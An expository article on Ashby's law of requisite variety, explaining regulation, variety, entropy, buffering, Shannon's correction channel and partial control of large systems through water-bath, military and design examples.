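# Partial regulation of complex systems and Ashby's law of requisite variety

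## What regulating a system means

In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, regulating a system means keeping some of its quantities within acceptable limits while events disturb them. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, the body regulates its own, and a central bank tries to regulate prices. In 1956 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved that the range of responses available to a regulator limits how well it can regulate, a result called the law of requisite variety. A laboratory water bath is enough to explain the law's few terms.

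A laboratory keeps its cell cultures warm in a tank of eight litres of water at 37 °C. Putting in a flask that holds a quarter of a litre of water at 4 °C cools the bath by one degree, and the same flask at 70 °C warms it by one degree (ignoring the glass and any heat lost to the room). Each flask is a *disturbance*, which is anything that would push the temperature out of its proper range if nothing responded. A draught or a patch of sunlight would also count. The *regulator* is whatever responds. It might be a thermostat wired to a heater, a technician with a hand on the switch or, in other settings, an institution.

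*Essential variables* are the few quantities that have to stay within limits. Ashby took the idea from physiology, where the limits are those needed for survival. Achterbergh and Vriens (2010), in *Organizations*, extend it to any variable that must stay within limits if someone is to reach a goal, so a technology firm can decide that its capacity to innovate is essential. The bath has one essential variable, its temperature. Its *acceptable outcomes* are the temperatures that the cultures tolerate, say 37 °C to the nearest degree. Nothing about water makes 37 °C better than 31 °C, so someone has to decide which temperatures are acceptable before regulation starts.

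### The table of outcomes

Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table. The disturbance determines the row. The regulator, knowing the row, chooses a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator wins if the outcome is acceptable.

Suppose that the bath can warm or cool its water by up to two degrees, and that its dial has three settings: 36, 37 and 38 °C. (Baths that both heat and cool are ordinary equipment. ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *Water Baths* (2010) describes units of this kind at a British research facility.) The table for this two-degree bath is:

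| Disturbance | Cool by 2° | Cool by 1° | Off | Heat by 1° | Heat by 2° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold flask | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 |
| No flask | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 |
| Hot flask | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 |

Every row contains a 37, so a regulator set to 37 can always reach it. It heats by one degree to offset the cold flask, stays off when there is no flask, and cools by one degree to offset the hot one. Every row also contains a 36 and a 38, so the regulator can reach the set temperature in every case, whatever the dial setting.

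A cheaper bath, with only one degree of heating or cooling, does less well:

| Disturbance | Cool by 1° | Off | Heat by 1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold flask | 35 | 36 | 37 |
| No flask | 36 | 37 | 38 |
| Hot flask | 37 | 38 | 39 |

With the dial at 37, this one-degree bath is as good as the expensive one. But at 38 it fails when the flask is cold, since no cell in the top row reaches 38, and at 36 it fails when the flask is hot.

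The regulator cannot change the table, which records the physics of the tank, flask and heater. The table would look the same if the heater ran on gas, and because it does not depend on the mechanism, the same layout works for a kidney or a ministry. A row can also stand for a combination of events, such as a cold flask arriving together with a draught, so the number of rows grows quickly. Ten separate events that may each happen or not happen give 1,024 rows.

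### Variety, entropy and mutual information

Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set its *variety*. A coin has a variety of two and a die a variety of six. Variety can also be expressed in *bits* by taking the base-2 logarithm of the count, so the coin has 1 bit and the die about 2.58. One bit is the variety of two possibilities, which a single yes-or-no answer can tell apart. Bits are often more convenient because they add where counts would multiply. A coin and a die thrown together have twelve joint results, or about 1 + 2.58 = 3.58 bits.

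A set's variety depends on which elements the observer tells apart. Someone who throws a red die and a blue die can distinguish 36 results, but only 21 if both dice are white and nobody keeps track of which is which. When people disagree about how much variety a system has, they are therefore sometimes disagreeing about which differences are worth distinguishing.

The flask has three possible conditions, so the bath's disturbances have a variety of three, or 1.58 bits. If the regulator always uses the same column of either table, the three disturbances produce three different temperatures. If it succeeds every time, they all produce the same temperature, which is a variety of one, or zero bits.

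Counting treats a rare possibility and a common one alike. *Entropy*, the measure that the mathematician Claude Shannon put at the centre of information theory in 1948, weights each possibility by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a fair coin this gives 1 bit, the same as the coin's variety. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten it gives 0.47 bits, although the variety is still 1 bit. Entropy equals variety in bits when all the possibilities are equally likely, and is lower otherwise. In a quiet laboratory, where there is no flask in 90% of checks, a cold one in 5% and a hot one in 5%, the disturbances still have a variety of 1.58 bits but an entropy of only 0.57 bits.

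*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells about another. In symbols,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Roll a fair die out of a friend's sight and tell the friend only whether the number is odd or even. The friend's uncertainty drops from 2.58 bits (six possibilities) to 1.58 (three), so parity carries 1 bit about the roll. Unreliable reports carry less than one might guess. If someone calls out the results of a fair coin and gets one in a hundred wrong, the calls carry 0.92 bits per toss. If the caller isn't looking and simply guesses, half the calls will still be right, yet they carry nothing at all.

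This gives a test of a water bath, which Ashby described in terms of a buyer choosing between two models. The buyer exposes both to the same day of flasks and draughts, then looks only at their temperature records. If the buyer can tell from a record when the cold flasks went in, that bath is regulating badly. For a perfect regulator held at one setting, the mutual information between disturbance and temperature is zero. A good bath must also hold the right temperature. A tub of melting ice stays at one temperature whatever anybody puts in it, at least while the ice lasts, but it would kill the cultures.

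### Responding to causes and responding to errors

In the game, the regulator knows the row before it responds. Likewise, a technician who sees a colleague bringing over a cold flask can turn up the heat before the flask goes into the water. Achterbergh and Vriens call this cause-controlled regulation. An ordinary thermostat is error-controlled, because it turns on the heater only after the flask has cooled the water.

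Error control is inherently flawed because it can act only after some error has occurred. The thermostat's only information about the flask is the temperature it is supposed to hold steady. If it held that temperature perfectly, nothing would switch the heater on. This hardly matters for a water bath, because a dip of two tenths of a degree triggers the heater without harming the cultures. Error control therefore suits essential variables that can stray a little before real damage begins, but not those for which the first error is fatal.

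Error control, however, requires very little knowledge. The technician has to know that a cold flask cools the bath and by how much, and people learn such things by watching errors happen, as Achterbergh and Vriens point out. The technician also cannot counter a disturbance that nobody thought to look for, such as a slow leak of heat through a cracked lid. A thermostat responds to the crack just as it responds to a flask, because it registers only the falling temperature.

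The technician and the thermostat both act on an observation, and in that sense both work in *closed loop*. (Many engineers reserve the term for error control, where the regulator observes the outcome itself.) An *open-loop* regulator acts without observing anything. A timer that runs the heater for ten minutes every hour is open loop, and so is a heater that somebody has left on. In the two tables above, an open-loop regulator is a single column chosen in advance. Moving from "off" to "heat by 1°" raises all three temperatures by a degree and leaves them just as far apart. A timer can still do well if the disturbances follow a schedule, because whoever sets the timer can match it to that schedule.

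Some disturbances need no response because the system itself absorbs them, which is called *buffering*. In a tank of eighty litres, the same cold flask lowers the temperature by about a tenth of a degree, and the cultures are unharmed even with the heater off. Achterbergh and Vriens illustrate all three kinds of protection with a medieval knight. His armour absorbs blows without any decision on his part, he parries the blows he sees coming, and he withdraws to treat the wounds he failed to prevent.

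### Regulation and control

In everyday speech, "regulation" and "control" mean much the same thing. Achterbergh and Vriens find that Ashby used "control" sometimes for everything involved in dealing with a complex system and sometimes only for setting its target. This report keeps the narrower use, in which *control* means choosing an outcome and *regulation* means holding it steady. In the laboratory, the person who turns the dial controls the bath's temperature, and the thermostat regulates it with its heating and cooling.

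Control depends on regulation. If the two-degree bath has a regulator that detects each flask before it arrives, the operator can set the dial to 36 °C in the morning, 38 °C at noon and 37 °C overnight, and get those temperatures whatever flasks arrive. For each setting, every row contains a response that produces the chosen temperature, so the temperature depends on the dial and no longer on the flasks. Perfect regulation makes complete control possible in the sense that disturbances no longer affect the outcome, so whoever chooses the target fully determines it.

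With the one-degree bath, the same person sets the dial to 38, a colleague puts in a cold flask, and the water settles at 37. The flask prevents the bath from holding 38, even though the bath regulates perfectly at 37. Control requires a regulator that can hold each outcome the controller might choose. A regulator that can hold only one outcome against every disturbance may be entirely adequate for that target, but nobody can use it to reliably hold a different one.

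### Partial regulation

Without cooling, the one-degree bath can only stay off or heat by 1°. If the target is again 37°, the regulator can heat to offset a cold flask and stay off when there is no flask, but it cannot offset a hot flask, and the water goes to 38°. Regulation reduces the number of possible temperatures from three to two, but one of those, 38°, is unacceptable. This is *partial regulation*, which reduces the variety of outcomes without confining them to the acceptable set. If the three flask conditions are equally likely, the entropy of the temperature falls from 1.58 bits to 0.92. Achterbergh and Vriens consider most regulators partial, because they block only some of the variety that reaches them.

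How poor the regulation is depends on things that the variety of outcomes leaves out, such as how often each outcome occurs. The heater-only bath has a variety of two outcomes whether hot flasks turn up once a year or daily, but it is fine for nearly every purpose in the first case and ruins cultures every day in the second.

A third response fixes this only if it is the right one. Restoring the cooling brings every outcome back to 37 °C. Adding a second heater instead would also give the regulator three responses ("off", "heat by 1°" and "heat by 2°"). It could then hold the water at exactly 38 °C against every flask, but that is one degree too warm.

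A table with three rows is easy to write out, but nobody can write one out for a national economy or a large hospital, and the people who run them have far fewer responses than there are rows. Since 2020 several writers have argued that the same shortage limits people's ability to monitor advanced AI systems and correct or stop them when needed. A shortage of responses does not by itself show that regulation will fail, because buffering may take care of many rows and others may never come up. The question is then how much of a complex system a limited regulator can govern.

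## Ashby's law of requisite variety, 1956

In chapter 11 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby counts cells in a table as a first step in working out how much a limited regulator can achieve. He initially sets regulation aside and considers only the game of rows and columns.

### Counting outcomes

The proof assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. So if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ. Both water-bath tables meet this condition (the "off" column contains 36, 37, 38).

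Let the table have r rows, one for each disturbance, and c columns, one for each response. The regulator picks one cell in every row and tries to end up with as few different outcomes as possible. Any single outcome, 37 °C for example, appears at most once per column and so at most c times in the whole table. It can therefore take care of at most c rows. If the picked cells contain n different outcomes, those outcomes cover at most n × c rows between them, and they have to cover all r. Hence n × c ≥ r, or

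n ≥ r/c

Ashby reached the same result by walking down the table. Having picked 37 in the first row, the regulator must switch to a new column in the second, because the old column has no other 37. It must switch again in the third row, and so on until it has used every column. The next row then forces a second outcome on it. (Where r/c isn't a whole number, round it up: eight disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes.)

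Now suppose that the laboratory's only disturbances are bottles of cold water. There are eight cases, ranging from no bottle to one of just over two litres, and they cool the bath from 37 °C by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 degrees. This is the best that a heater can do with one, two, four and eight settings:

| Responses | Heater settings | Resulting temperatures (°C) | Fewest outcomes | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
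| 1 | Off | 30 to 37 | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| 2 | Off, 4° | 34, 35, 36, 37 | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 4 | Off, 2°, 4°, 6° | 36, 37 | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 8 | Off, 1°, 2° … 7° | 37 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

As before, one fixed response removes no variety. A heater that always heats by 4° only shifts the eight temperatures, which then run from 34° to 41°. With two settings, the regulator leaves the heater off for the four smallest loads and heats by 4° for the four largest, which brings both groups of temperatures into the same range.

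The last column of the table shows the same bound in bits. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, so the bound becomes

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

where V(O), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. This is the law of requisite variety. One more bit of response can remove at most one bit from the outcomes. Ashby's more picturesque version was that "only variety can destroy variety".

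The bound is a minimum, and a regulator reaches it only if its responses suit the table. If the heater's settings were "off" and "7°" instead of "off" and "4°", it would still have two responses, but it could bring only the smallest and largest loads to the same temperature, leaving at least seven outcomes instead of four. With "off" and "1°", it could reach four outcomes, but they would be 31, 33, 35 and 37 °C, a range of six degrees instead of three. The cultures would therefore fare worse than with the "off" and "4°" heater, even though both heaters leave the same variety.

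### Buffering

In practice the same response to two different disturbances often gives the same outcome, which breaks the condition about columns. Ashby noticed that one of his own tables did this: a player who made the same move against all five disturbances got three outcomes, not five. He therefore let each outcome appear up to k times in a column. One outcome can then take care of k × c rows, and the bound drops by log₂ k bits:

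V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, with K = log₂ k

K measures buffering. In a tank about twice the size, the eight bottles cool the water by roughly half as much, from 0 to 3.5 degrees in half-degree steps. If a half-degree difference doesn't matter, so that 36.5 counts as 37 and 35.5 as 36, the bottles produce only four distinct outcomes with the heater off, two bottles for each. Then k is 2 and K is 1 bit. A heater with two settings, "off" and "2°", reduces the four outcomes to two, while the smaller tank needed four settings to achieve this.

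People often quote the law in a stronger form, that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1993, revised 2001), Heylighen and Joslyn reject this form because it leaves out K. Their example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. They attribute this to a spontaneous loss of variety, of which buffering is one case. Alternatively, the bacterium may only need to respond to whether conditions are getting better or worse, however many chemicals surround it, and two responses are enough for that.

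### The entropy form

Ashby gave a second proof, in Shannon's notation, for disturbances that keep fluctuating and have probabilities. With buffering included, and with E for the essential variable, D for the disturbance and R for the response, the result is

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances. H(R) is the entropy of the responses as the regulator actually uses them, so a setting it never selects adds nothing. H(R|D) is the variation that remains in the responses when the disturbance stays the same. It is zero if the regulator always responds to a given disturbance in the same way, and it equals H(R) if the responses are independent of the disturbances. K is again buffering, now measured in bits. When the response is fixed, the outcome can vary by up to K bits less than the disturbance.

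The proof takes three steps.

1. The definition of K means that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K.
2. Learning the response cannot, on average, make anyone less certain of the outcome, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R).
3. The entropy of disturbance and response taken together is both H(D) + H(R|D) and H(R) + H(D|R). Therefore H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R), and putting this into the first two steps gives the inequality.

Nothing in the argument depends on which of the three quantities causes which.

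The term H(R|D) appears in Ashby's 1956 proof and K appears on the next page, but the chapter has no single formula with both. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, credit H(R|D) to Aulin and regard it as only implicit in Ashby. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) likewise cites a 1979 work by Aulin-Ahmavaara for the four-term form.

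The two terms in R combine into something more useful. As Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, point out, H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between disturbance and response, so the law becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K

According to the same paper, control theorists later derived this restatement independently. It depends on how closely the responses track the disturbances, and no longer on the size of the repertoire.

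The eight-setting heater can hold the small tank at 37 °C against every bottle, but not if somebody chooses its setting by rolling an eight-sided die. If the bottles are equally likely, H(D) and H(R) are both 3 bits, but H(R|D) is also 3 bits, so the mutual information is zero and the bound is back at 3 bits. The actual entropy is 3.70 bits, with the bath varying over fifteen temperatures from 30 to 44 °C, which is worse for the cultures than leaving the heater off.

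If the same heater has a sensor that detects only whether a bottle is one of the four smaller or four larger ones, the sensor supplies 1 bit and the outcomes keep at least 2 bits. The heater then does no better with eight settings than with two. Heylighen and Joslyn call this need to match actions to disturbances the law of requisite knowledge. They add that it becomes harder to satisfy as the number of possible actions grows, because a blind choice is less likely to be right.

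### Shannon's correction channel

Ashby found that his inequality closely resembled a result in telephone engineering, Theorem 10 of Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, and noise flips one in a hundred. An observer who sees the digits both as sent and as received passes corrections to the receiver over a separate line, the correction channel. This channel's *capacity*, the most information it can carry per second, must at least equal the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what the sender sent, which here is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second.

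Write x for the digits sent, y for the digits received and z for the corrections. The proof that a narrower channel will fail comes down to

H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y) − H(z)

The uncertainty left after correction is at least the original uncertainty minus what the correction channel carries, the same subtraction as in H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). Ashby equates the noise with the disturbance and the correction channel with the regulator. The message becomes "a message of entropy zero" because the regulator has to deliver constancy. A regulator therefore cannot remove more variety than it can carry as a communication channel from disturbance to response. In a later paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted in 1991), Ashby recalled that he noticed the connection to Shannon's work only after finding the law.

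Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, a survey of systems thinking, goes further and calls the law a restatement of Theorem 10, but the law restates only half of the theorem. Shannon also proved that a correction channel of sufficient capacity, with the right coding, removes all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. Ashby's law has no equivalent guarantee, because a regulator may have the information it needs but be unable to act on it. Shannon's receiver can change any digit to a 0 or a 1, so it can make every correction it receives. But a technician who learns that somebody has put a hot flask into a bath with no cooling cannot correct the temperature.

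An exercise in Ashby's chapter applies the channel limit to a general who faces an army of ten divisions. Each division can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, which makes ten million in all. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers. Each of them sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code that carries 2 bits per letter. Together they carry

10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day

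or about one-seventeenth of what the enemy can generate. Ashby's answer is that this is "grossly insufficient" for complete regulation. The next exercise supposes that the intelligence is complete but that the general dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day. That comes to 360,000 bits, about one twenty-eighth of the total.

When the two exercises are combined, any link between the enemy's moves and the general's responses must pass through both the signallers and the dictation, so the narrower channel sets the limit. The general's orders can match at most 360,000 bits a day of the enemy's variety, leaving at least 9.64 million unmatched. Ten more signallers would not change either figure, because dictation is the narrower channel. The general may still win, since many manoeuvres need no reply and divisional commanders can answer others themselves, but he cannot personally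 counter every manoeuvre.

### What the inequality leaves out

Enough variety does not guarantee good regulation. The heater governed by a die, for example, has as much variety as its disturbances and makes matters worse. In *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) extend the law to systems described at several levels of detail. They point out that comparing a system's variety with its environment's can prove that the system is unable to cope, but never that it is able to. Ryan reverses the inequality, writing it as V(O) ≤ V(D) − V(R), and wrongly infers that a regulator with more variety than its disturbances counters them perfectly.

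Another of Ashby's exercises concerns an insect that faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second, so it has to take in at most 10 bits a second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres that carry 20 bits a second each. Ashby concludes that this is enough for the insect to defend itself, because the nerve can carry 200 times what is needed. That slightly overstates the result, since the calculation shows only that the nerve's capacity is no obstacle. The insect would still be in trouble if its eyes could not tell a wasp from a leaf, or if it had nowhere to hide.

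Disturbances should be counted by the responses they need. If a draught and a small flask both cool the bath by one degree, they need the same response and should count as one disturbance. Ryan notes in a footnote that the law relies heavily on this way of counting, and that real applications are valid only if they follow it. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam build it into their definitions by merging any two states of the environment that do not need different behaviour. So a list of a thousand things that could go wrong in a hospital does not show that the hospital needs a thousand responses, or even ten.

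*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) avoids the difficulty by fixing the task before measuring anything. If a challenge comes in two equally likely forms, each needing its own response, and the regulator responds wrongly with probability ε, then every link in the chain from sensor to action must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits about the challenge, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. To be right nine times in ten, a regulator needs at least 0.53 bits per challenge. A regulator that observes nothing is right only half the time, unless the challenges are predictable or one response works against both forms, in which case no information needs to flow.

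The inequality also has no term for the value of the outcome. Girolami and colleagues note that a reduction in entropy does not distinguish one fixed final state from another. The tub of melting ice, for example, has zero entropy, but the cultures are dead. They conclude that the proper measure of regulation is a cost function, which assigns each result a number for how bad it is. The inequality also has no term for the cost of the responses. Heylighen and Joslyn advise maximising a system's internal variety because the possible disturbances are unlimited, but this does not follow from the law. A response that costs a million pounds adds as much to V(R) as one that costs nothing, and their own point about blind choice is a reason to limit the number of responses.

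The law also omits time, because Ashby assumed that the regulator in his game completes its response before the disturbance takes effect, as a mouse may reach its hole before the cat's claws arrive. He devoted the following chapter to cases in which this is impossible, and mentioned some ways organisms and economies gain speed, such as sheathed nerve fibres and cabling news of a perishable cargo ahead of the ship. A technician who knows which bottle is coming and has the right heater setting for it satisfies the inequality, even if they cross the laboratory too slowly to save the cultures.

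### The charge of tautology

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that the law is not generally applicable and is only a "limited tautology". Dewhurst believed that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers. Dewhurst accepted that the law offers one strategy among others in certain situations.

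Ashby himself recognized that the law is a matter of logic, writing that it "owes nothing to experiment". He said no new device or circuit could overthrow it, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table, and he compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. It is therefore odd that Girolami and colleagues call the law essentially a formulation of the second law of thermodynamics. Physical regulators must also obey thermodynamics, but the counting proof uses no physics, so Ashby's law would hold even if the second law were false.

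Ashby was less careful about the difference between the law and its applications. A few pages after saying that experiment had no bearing on the law, he used it to conclude that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", and added that the future would have to test whether this was true. Later events could test whether Germany met the theorem's conditions, such as whether the responses really had to pass through one man, but they could not test the theorem itself. Dewhurst's contradictory phenomena can only be systems that fail such conditions. If a system breaks the condition about columns, anyone who applies the simple form of the law to it will get a wrong answer.

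A harder objection is that a defender of the law can interpret its terms to fit any result. If a regulator with two responses copes with a hundred disturbances, the defender can always reply that buffering absorbed the rest, or that the disturbances needed only two different responses. Used this way, the law predicts nothing. To avoid this, D and K must be settled before looking at how well the regulator does. K can be measured, since it describes what happens while the response stays fixed. A laboratory can leave the heater off, put in each of the eight bottles in turn and read the thermometer. If it finds eight temperatures, and heating shifts all of them by the same amount, then the laboratory knows before buying a heater with two settings that it will not hold that bath at 37 °C.

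Dewhurst's warning about missed options is fair to the slogan "only variety can destroy variety", but less fair to the full inequality, H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K. Someone who believes the slogan will look for more responses. The inequality shows other ways to improve regulation, such as a bigger tank, a better sensor, or a rule against putting two-litre bottles in the bath.

The inequality can also show which repairs will not work. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, makes this point about regulators whose information channel is too narrow, a fault that better rules for choosing responses or stronger actuators will not fix. For linear systems, *Canonical Models and the Law of Requisite Variety* (Casti, 1985) relates the law to two standard questions that control engineers can ask about a particular machine: whether the available inputs can drive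 it to a given state (reachability) and whether its state can be determined from its outputs (observability).

Ashby also used the law in reverse, to estimate the variety of disturbances from the capacity of a regulator. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room at most once every five seconds, which is 0.63 bits a second, and can put the wheel in one of fifty positions each second, which is 5.64 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that call for a response do not normally amount to more than about 6.3 bits a second. The sea looks much more varied than that. Part of the difference is due to buffering by the hull, and part to constraint, meaning patterns in the disturbances that make their real variety smaller than it looks. Ashby relied on constraint when he turned to very large systems.

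## Partial control of very large systems, 1956 to 1958

Ashby devoted chapter 13 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to cases in which the regulator is far smaller than the system. For example, an ecologist who wants to keep an infection down in the wild must consider climate, soil, predators, competitors and the hosts' reactions, and an economist who wants to prevent a slump must consider prices, labour supply, consumer demand and raw material costs. Ashby returned to such cases in a 1958 paper on what the law of requisite variety and Shannon's Theorem 10 imply for regulating extremely complex systems.

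Ashby argued that the variety of the disturbances, rather than size itself, is usually the main reason these systems are hard to regulate. This variety tends to grow with size because uncertainty about each part's initial state counts as a disturbance, and each part is also open to outside influences. But an eighty-litre water bath is easier to keep at 37 °C than an eight-litre one, even though it holds ten times as many molecules.

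If a regulator's channel capacity is fixed, the law limits the total regulation it can achieve, however it is arranged internally. The regulator can still choose where to apply that capacity. Ashby's ecologist can try to prevent outbreaks or to stop them spreading, and can concentrate on viruses or on bacilli. A psychotherapist has to decide which symptoms to treat and which to neglect.

The general who faces ten divisions has the same kind of choice. With his 360,000 bits of orders a day, he can match 36% of what one division does and ignore the other nine, or spread his orders over all ten and match 3.6% of what each does. Both plans match the same number of bits, but their results may be very different because some bits matter more than others. If only one division threatens his supply road, he may lose nothing by ignoring the rest.

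Ashby compared this change of outlook to one that the statistician Ronald Fisher had brought about. Before Fisher, people assumed that a cleverer statistician could always get more information out of the same data. Fisher showed that there was a maximum, and from then on a statistician's job was to get close to it.

A regulator of a very large system must also make do with partial knowledge, and some partial knowledge is much more useful than the rest. Ashby used multiplication as an example. Someone who knows only that odd times odd is odd, and that every other pairing gives an even number, can still tell whether any product is odd or even. But someone who has memorised only 2 × 2, 2 × 4 and 4 × 4 cannot go on to 4 × 8. An economist who sorts the state of a whole economy into "boom" and "slump" hopes for knowledge like the odd-and-even rule. This simplification works only if the two categories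 are enough to predict what comes next.

### One man-power

Ashby applied this limit to a dictator when he remarked that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was one man-power. If Hitler had dictated orders at the general's rate, he would have needed more than six months to send a separate yes or no to each of Germany's some 70 million inhabitants.

One man-power limits how many separate circumstances a ruler can answer individually, but not how much a single answer can do. An order that everyone must register with the police takes few bits and reaches the whole population, and a decision for or against war takes one bit and can change every life in the country.

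Delegation weakens the claim further. A hundred thousand officials who decide individual cases can add up to a hundred thousand man-power, which serves the dictator's ends so far as they do what he wants. Ashby's figure therefore applies only to responses that had to go through Hitler himself, including choosing, instructing and dismissing officials.

Testing the figure, like testing the law, requires defining its terms first. A historian would have to specify which outcomes depended on Hitler's own decisions, then find out how many such decisions he could make in a day.

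### Three ways out

Ashby listed three remedies for a regulator whose capacity is too small. One is to lower the standard, which he called somewhat trivial, though it can be very effective. For example, a heater with two settings is enough against the eight bottles of cold water if the cultures tolerate anything from 34 to 37 °C. Another is to enlarge the regulator, such as by giving the general a second person to dictate orders. If nothing works, the organism perishes, which Ashby noted is extremely common.

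Ashby gave most of his attention to the remaining remedy, finding a constraint. Ten events that may each happen or not have a variety of 10 bits, but only 9 if two of them always happen together. If a single cause always produces all ten, and none occurs without it, the variety is 1 bit, and a regulator with two responses may be enough. A companion paper, *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), gave the example of a chair. Four separate objects moving in space have 24 degrees of freedom in total, but the four legs of a chair have only 6 because they move as one.

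Ashby wrote that when a regulator's capacity is fixed, finding a constraint is the only way to make impossible regulation possible. This is too strong, because his own analysis includes a term for buffering, and the laboratory can increase buffering by buying a bigger tank. A constraint can also stop holding. If the ten events begin to occur separately, the regulator with two responses will fail, perhaps after years of working perfectly.

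### A year of disturbances

Ashby used repetition more than any other constraint. A cough reflex clears dust from the throat repeatedly over a lifetime, and a lifeboat goes out each time a ship gets into trouble. He found it hard to think of any regulation that happens only once, and his only example was an observatory's plans for a supernova.

Suppose three kinds of disturbance, a draught, sunshine and a cold object, affect a water bath. Each needs its own response (the cold object takes more heating than the draught), and 400 disturbances arrive in a year. There are then 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances for the year, a variety of 400 × 1.585 = 634 bits. The correct sequence of responses has the same variety. Directing the bath by telephone, one response at a time, would therefore require a line that could carry 634 bits a year.

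The alternative is to choose a rule once and build a machine that follows it. A rule assigns one of three responses to each of the three disturbances, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules, and only one gives the right response to every disturbance. Picking it takes log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. The designer supplies these bits once, and the machine then supplies 634 bits of correct response every year.

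The law still applies here, because the machine has to tell three disturbances apart and make a different response to each, which takes 1.58 bits of information on every occasion. It gets that information from the air and the water, so the designer doesn't have to provide it.

The saving also holds if the disturbances arrive in an unpredictable order, as long as the right response to each one stays the same. If someone moved the bath to a different room every month, and each room needed a new rule, the designer would have to supply another 4.75 bits each time. If the right rule changed with every disturbance, choosing rules would take more bits than choosing the responses directly.

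Judging whether the year went well requires a rule for combining the four hundred individual results. Ashby pointed out that someone with three lottery tickets is pleased if one of them wins, but someone tried for murder three times gains little from one acquittal. A laboratory likewise has to decide whether it wants a small average error over the year or no serious failures, and a bath that meets one standard may not meet the other.

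### Selection in bits

Picking one rule out of 27 is an example of what Ashby called *selection*, the narrowing of many possibilities to few. He measured selection by the fall in variety, and he treated all design as selection. To see how much design a machine needs, he suggested imagining that the designer has to give every instruction by telephone. The amount of design is then the number of bits the designer has to send. Buying one of three radios, choosing between three circuit diagrams and setting a three-way switch on a finished set are all selections of 1.58 bits.

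The amount of selection depends on the alternatives and cannot be worked out from the finished object alone. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a penny stamp made up of 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities. Specifying the stamp dot by dot takes 15,000 × 3.32, or about 49,800 bits. If the Queen picks the same stamp from three finished designs, her choice takes 1.58 bits. Both figures are correct, because somebody else did nearly all of the selecting before the designs reached her.

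The information supplied by successive selections adds up, and the total has to reach the amount needed. Singling out one card from a pack of 52 takes log₂ 52 = 5.70 bits. Naming the suit supplies 2 bits and leaves thirteen cards. A further choice of 3 bits can sort those thirteen into eight groups, but at least one group will contain two or more cards. The two choices total 5 bits, so they cannot be relied on to identify the card, and something else has to supply the missing 0.70 bits.

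Selection can come from any source, including chance. In another of Ashby's examples, a husband decides that the family's new car must cost less than £1,000, his wife narrows the choice to two models, and a coin toss decides between them. Roman generals, he noted, left some of their decisions to the flight of birds or the entrails of a sheep. He used "chance" to mean only a source uncorrelated with the matter in hand. Yesterday's price of a gold share would serve as a random number in an experiment on a rat in a maze, but not in a study of the stock market.

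Choosing at random settles a decision but doesn't ensure a good one. Tossing a coin is enough if the couple would be happy with either car. But if one car has a cracked axle, they will end up with it half the time. When only some of the possibilities are acceptable, random choice has to be combined with a test that rejects the others.

### Searching by halves

Testing a large number of possibilities can take far too long. Ashby imagined someone looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. A machine that examined a million atoms a second would need some 3 × 10⁵⁷ centuries. If it could instead determine which half of the universe contained the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, it would need only 243 tests, because 2²⁴³ is slightly more than 10⁷³. At one test a second, this would take just over four minutes.

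Halving works only if one test can rule out a whole group of possibilities. A combination lock that does nothing until every wheel is right allows no such test, because each failure rules out only one combination.

Ashby illustrated the advantage of testing components separately with a system of a thousand components that have a hundred possible settings each. Testing whole combinations at one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years, and a device that tested a million every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. If each component can be tested separately, only 100,000 tests are needed, which would take little more than a day at one a second.

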